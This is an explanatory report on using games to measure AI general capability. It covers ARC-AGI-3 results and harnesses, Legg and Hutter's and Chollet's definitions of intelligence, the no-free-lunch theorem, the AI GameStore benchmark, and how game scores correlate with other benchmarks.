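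The standard scores don't rise steadily with effort. Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" and 17.5% at low effort. ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting, so chance may explain part of this difference, as well as part of any small gap between models.

### Harnesses built for the test

Other developers have built custom harnesses that do more than keep the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three agents with such harnesses at 99% to 100% by July 2026. One of them writes a program to simulate the game, checks that program, and then uses it to plan. These agents played the public games, which their developers could study beforehand, and the developers reported the scores themselves.

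In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. ARC Prize still lists Opus 5 at its standard score of 30.16%.

ARC Prize's 2026 competition is a stricter test of purpose-built systems because they must play hidden games without internet access and on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent runs an open-source Qwen model for nine hours on one graphics processor. It tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful programs. It doesn't train on the hidden games.

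Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% on the private leaderboard. Both entries scored about as high as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the standard harness. But their developers built them for this test, and they may have played different games than GPT-6.2 Astra did, so the similar scores don't mean the underlying models are equally capable.

### Human parity in actions

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize concludes that the model has passed human parity by this measure. It also found that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even once AI could solve the games.

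Astra seems to do this by keeping notes on positions, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test, it could also write and run programs. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize points out that the human testers had no such tools, so the results of that test reflect the model and its tools together.

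An AI system can match humans in the number of actions it takes and still cost much more. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a human participant, before bonuses. An agent can also evaluate many possible moves before making one, and the score counts only the move it makes.

It is also hard to know how unfamiliar these games still are to the newest models. A company could train a model on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests. On one of them, Gemini 3 used the test's colour codes correctly although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. There is no comparable evidence for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones.

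ARC Prize checks for such training by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but it has contradicted itself about which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize describes them as harder in its later testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games, which fits the earlier description.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and are much simpler than the real world. Marcus, a sceptic about current AI, also finds the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expects many problems with open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early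 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

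## What results on many games can say about general capability

Agent57 passed the human reference in all 57 Atari games, and by November 2026 several language models had near-perfect scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. General capability is a much broader claim. It means being able to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks that nobody prepared the system for. Inferring it from game scores takes three premises:

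- The games represent a larger set of tasks. The Atari games do this poorly, since they all run on one console and five of them are enough to predict an agent's median over all 57.
- The score reflects an ability to learn, rather than knowledge or practice the system already had. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to reach the human reference in Skiing.
- Systems that do well at games also do well at other work.

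### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing a sample of games by including every environment that a computer could simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ*. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale where it never exceeds 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

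Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

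Nobody can calculate *Υ* exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment, which means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition and looks for a practical substitute for evaluating real agents.

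Even an exact score would be little evidence of how well a system plays the games people play. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, far too few to state the rules of chess.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to an environment's complexity, and that this number should be small for any reasonable language. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

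### Chollet's definition

The formula adds up rewards without accounting for how much an agent knew or practised beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

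Developers can raise a system's skill at a game as far as they like by giving it unlimited knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet's example is a program that stores a huge table of game situations with a good action for each, and in a new situation looks up the most similar one. With enough recorded play, it could do well at any video game. Adding more situations from one game would make it better at that game without helping it with any other task.

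A strong human chess player must have used a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. Deep Blue played strong chess without this ability, although researchers in the 1970s had expected that a machine would need it. According to Chollet, the work taught researchers little that applied beyond similar board games. OpenAI Five beat top Dota 2 players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. When the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

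Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so one could calculate a general fitness score, but even the fittest person can't survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits, since people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. He concludes that tests of general AI should use the human range of tasks and assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and space.

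ARC-AGI-3 follows this approach, but it can't control for what a language model has already learned from its training data. Chollet wrote that such a test should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, which could exclude every current language model.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no learner can be good at everything, which might seem to make general capability impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learner classifies 50% of unseen examples correctly.

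For example, in a game with four doors, a player might open three and find treasure behind each. Of the 16 possible arrangements of treasure and empty rooms, two fit what the player has seen, one with treasure behind the fourth door and one without. If all 16 are equally likely, any rule for guessing what is behind the fourth door will be right half the time. The first three doors don't help the player guess, because this assumption makes each door's contents independent of the others'.

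The proof is correct, but real problems don't come from such a uniform mixture. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, yet real datasets usually compress well because they contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues found that very different fields share some of these patterns. Networks designed for images also learned from tables of airline delays and online clicks, which have no spatial structure. Language models favoured simple sequences even before training.

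One learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem does not apply to it either. Because of the theorem, anyone who calls an ability "general" still needs to say which tasks it covers.

People design games to be learnable, with rules short enough to explain and familiar ideas such as enemies, keys and gravity. This structure helps an agent transfer skills between games, but it also means an agent could be good at nearly all games without being equally good at less structured problems.

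### AI GameStore: all the games people could design

*AI GameStore*, by Ying, Truong and colleagues, makes the fullest case for treating games as a test of general intelligence. It proposes measuring how well a system learns all the games that people could design for other people, compared with human players who get the same amount of play. Ying and colleagues argue that these games are a better test than Legg and Hutter's set, which consists mostly of games nobody would want to play. Their reason is that people invent and pass on games partly to prepare for real challenges. Together, such games should exercise most of the abilities people need, from planning to guessing what others intend.

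This is a plausible argument for breadth, though it doesn't show that games exercise those abilities in the right proportions. People also choose games because they are fun, so games may not represent the many kinds of important work that aren't.

Ying and colleagues drew their sample from the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games that someone could play within a few minutes without specialist knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote simplified versions of 100 of them. The researchers tested and corrected these versions, which took about half an hour per game.

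They recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven language models that accept images played all 100, three times each. The game paused every second while the model chose its next actions, so slow thinking cost it nothing. With the median person at 100, the models' geometric means were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 |
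| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 4.7 |

In an appendix table, Opus 4.5 ranks behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table's caption refers to all 100 games, but its geometric means are those of the ten public games.

The models got almost nowhere in 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human level in the rest, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that a model typically played 8% as well as a person. The average also depends on the researchers' choice to count any score below 1 as 1. Under that rule, a model that scores 0 in 35 games and 20 in the other 65 has a geometric mean of 7. With a minimum of 0.1, its mean would be about 3.

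Ying and colleagues also rated what each game demands. Here are the models' scores for 98 of the games, grouped by main demand:

| Main demand | Games | Models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising and matching what is on the screen | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and precise movement | 38 | 8.3 |
| Predicting how objects will move | 6 | 6.9 |
| Several demands equally | 29 | 4.7 |
| Working out hidden rules | 3 | 4.2 |
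| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Understanding other characters | 1 | 3.4 |

Working out hidden rules and planning are probably closest to what people mean by general intelligence, but only seven games mainly test either one, and none mainly tests memory. The sample is therefore much narrower than the argument behind it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the games as mostly casual and quick to learn. Every game uses only the keyboard. Each also lasts two minutes, so none shows whether a model can follow a plan for hours. Story games, simulations and real-time strategy games are also scarce.

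In a later result from the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 on the ten public games using the Claude Code harness, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 in the standard harness. Ying and colleagues attribute the improvement to the harness, but the model changed too. With only ten games, the older model's margin of error ran from 2.1 to 16.9, so the improvement could be due to chance. These scores date from early 2026 and are probably a poor guide to current models, because ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly later that year.

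### Closed rules, clear scores and cheap practice

Critics' more basic objection to game tests is that games differ from most work, and a larger sample of games would not change that. Games have fixed rules and a clear score, and a system can easily replay them. Most work lacks at least one of these features. A scientist choosing a research question gets no score for the choice, and a manager can't repeat a year to see whether another decision would have worked better.

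Chollet's lookup table depends on these advantages. It can master a game because the game can supply as many examples as needed. Driving is harder to learn this way, and Chollet cites a study in which 30 million recorded situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by imitation. Research on AI in games shows a similar divide. Luo and colleagues find in their 2026 survey that tests of play within fixed limits are well established, but that evidence is weaker for sustained work, such as repeatedly revising a game's software.

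One reply is that breadth and novelty matter more than realism. On this view, a realistic task is poor evidence of general capability if the developers trained for it, and a board game that is new to the system can be a better test of learning than a familiar office task. Chollet himself recommends tasks that are unknown to both the system and its developers. Epoch AI uses its Earthborne Rangers benchmark, EBR-bench, as a proxy for learning on the job.

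The reply supports the first two premises, about sampling and prior knowledge, but not the third. Ying and colleagues required every game to have a score that rises as the player makes progress, levels of increasing difficulty, and enough lives to learn from mistakes. All the games will share these helpful features, however varied they become.

Designers can remove some of this help. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't tell players the goal, and in EBR-bench the agent has to discover which 21 objectives count. It is harder to build a game in which success takes months to become clear or people disagree about what success is. Researchers can partly test whether that matters in practice by checking whether the systems that do best at games also do best elsewhere.

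### Game scores and other abilities

Language models that do well on games mostly do well on other tests too. In *The Token Games*, where models set puzzles for one another, the models' ratings had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with five other tests, including tests of science questions and software engineering. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. AI GameStore reports a correlation of 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, but that figure comes from only seven models, and the differences among the top six on the games were not statistically significant.

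Game scores seem to reflect general capability about as well as scores on other AI tests do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and 0.68 when the tests belong to different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation between models, which accounts for about half of it. BALROG, a collection of games, has a weight of 0.27 in that sum, close to the 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science and the 0.23 for one of software engineering.

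Other results are weaker, or at least interpreted differently. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compares a set of two-player games with nine standard tests, finds no correlation above 0.66, and takes this as a sign that the games measure something distinct. *LLM CHESS* (2025) finds an only slightly higher correlation, 0.686, between chess ratings and a programming test, but describes it as moderately strong. If the chess ratings and test scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance 9% of the time, which implies that the result rests on about seven models.

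The kind of game also matters. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) finds that scores in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, correlate with scores in mathematics and coding, while Candy Crush scores correlate mainly with coding. But with only eight models and 20 outside tests, some of these correlations could easily be due to chance. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) finds that logical reasoning correlates with success at both games and question-and-answer tests, while social skills and abilities such as working memory correlate more with success at games. This gives some support to the idea that games reveal abilities that written questions miss.

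All these correlations are hard to interpret because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose there are four generations of three models each, and every model beats all models from earlier generations at both chess and coding. Within each generation, however, the coding ranking is the reverse of the chess ranking. The rank correlation over all 12 models is still 0.89. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. A high correlation may therefore be of little use in predicting which of two current models is better at other work.

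Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general pattern. One underlying ability may improve performance at everything, or companies may be working separately on many abilities at once. Both would produce similar correlations, but a smaller pattern slightly favours the second explanation. Several Claude models were better at using computers than their overall level suggested, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A test set in the factory-building game Factorio followed the same pattern as the computer tasks. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* similarly groups chess puzzles with software engineering and office work, but warns that many pairs of tests have few models in common.

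The reason for a correlation between game scores and other abilities matters because the correlation may not hold once developers start training for games. AlphaZero was superhuman at chess but could do nothing outside board games. The GameScaling models learned to play Minecraft but became much worse at text tests. If one underlying ability drove all the scores, game training should have raised the text scores too. A game score is better evidence about other work when developers did not train the system specially for games, but companies rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to know whether they did.

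A correlation between models also does not show how they compare with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so a single scale for both can mislead. *LLM CHESS* reports that in 2025, models that could beat most people in programming contests still played chess badly. Conversely, a model that matches people at new games may still be far below them at work that is harder for it.
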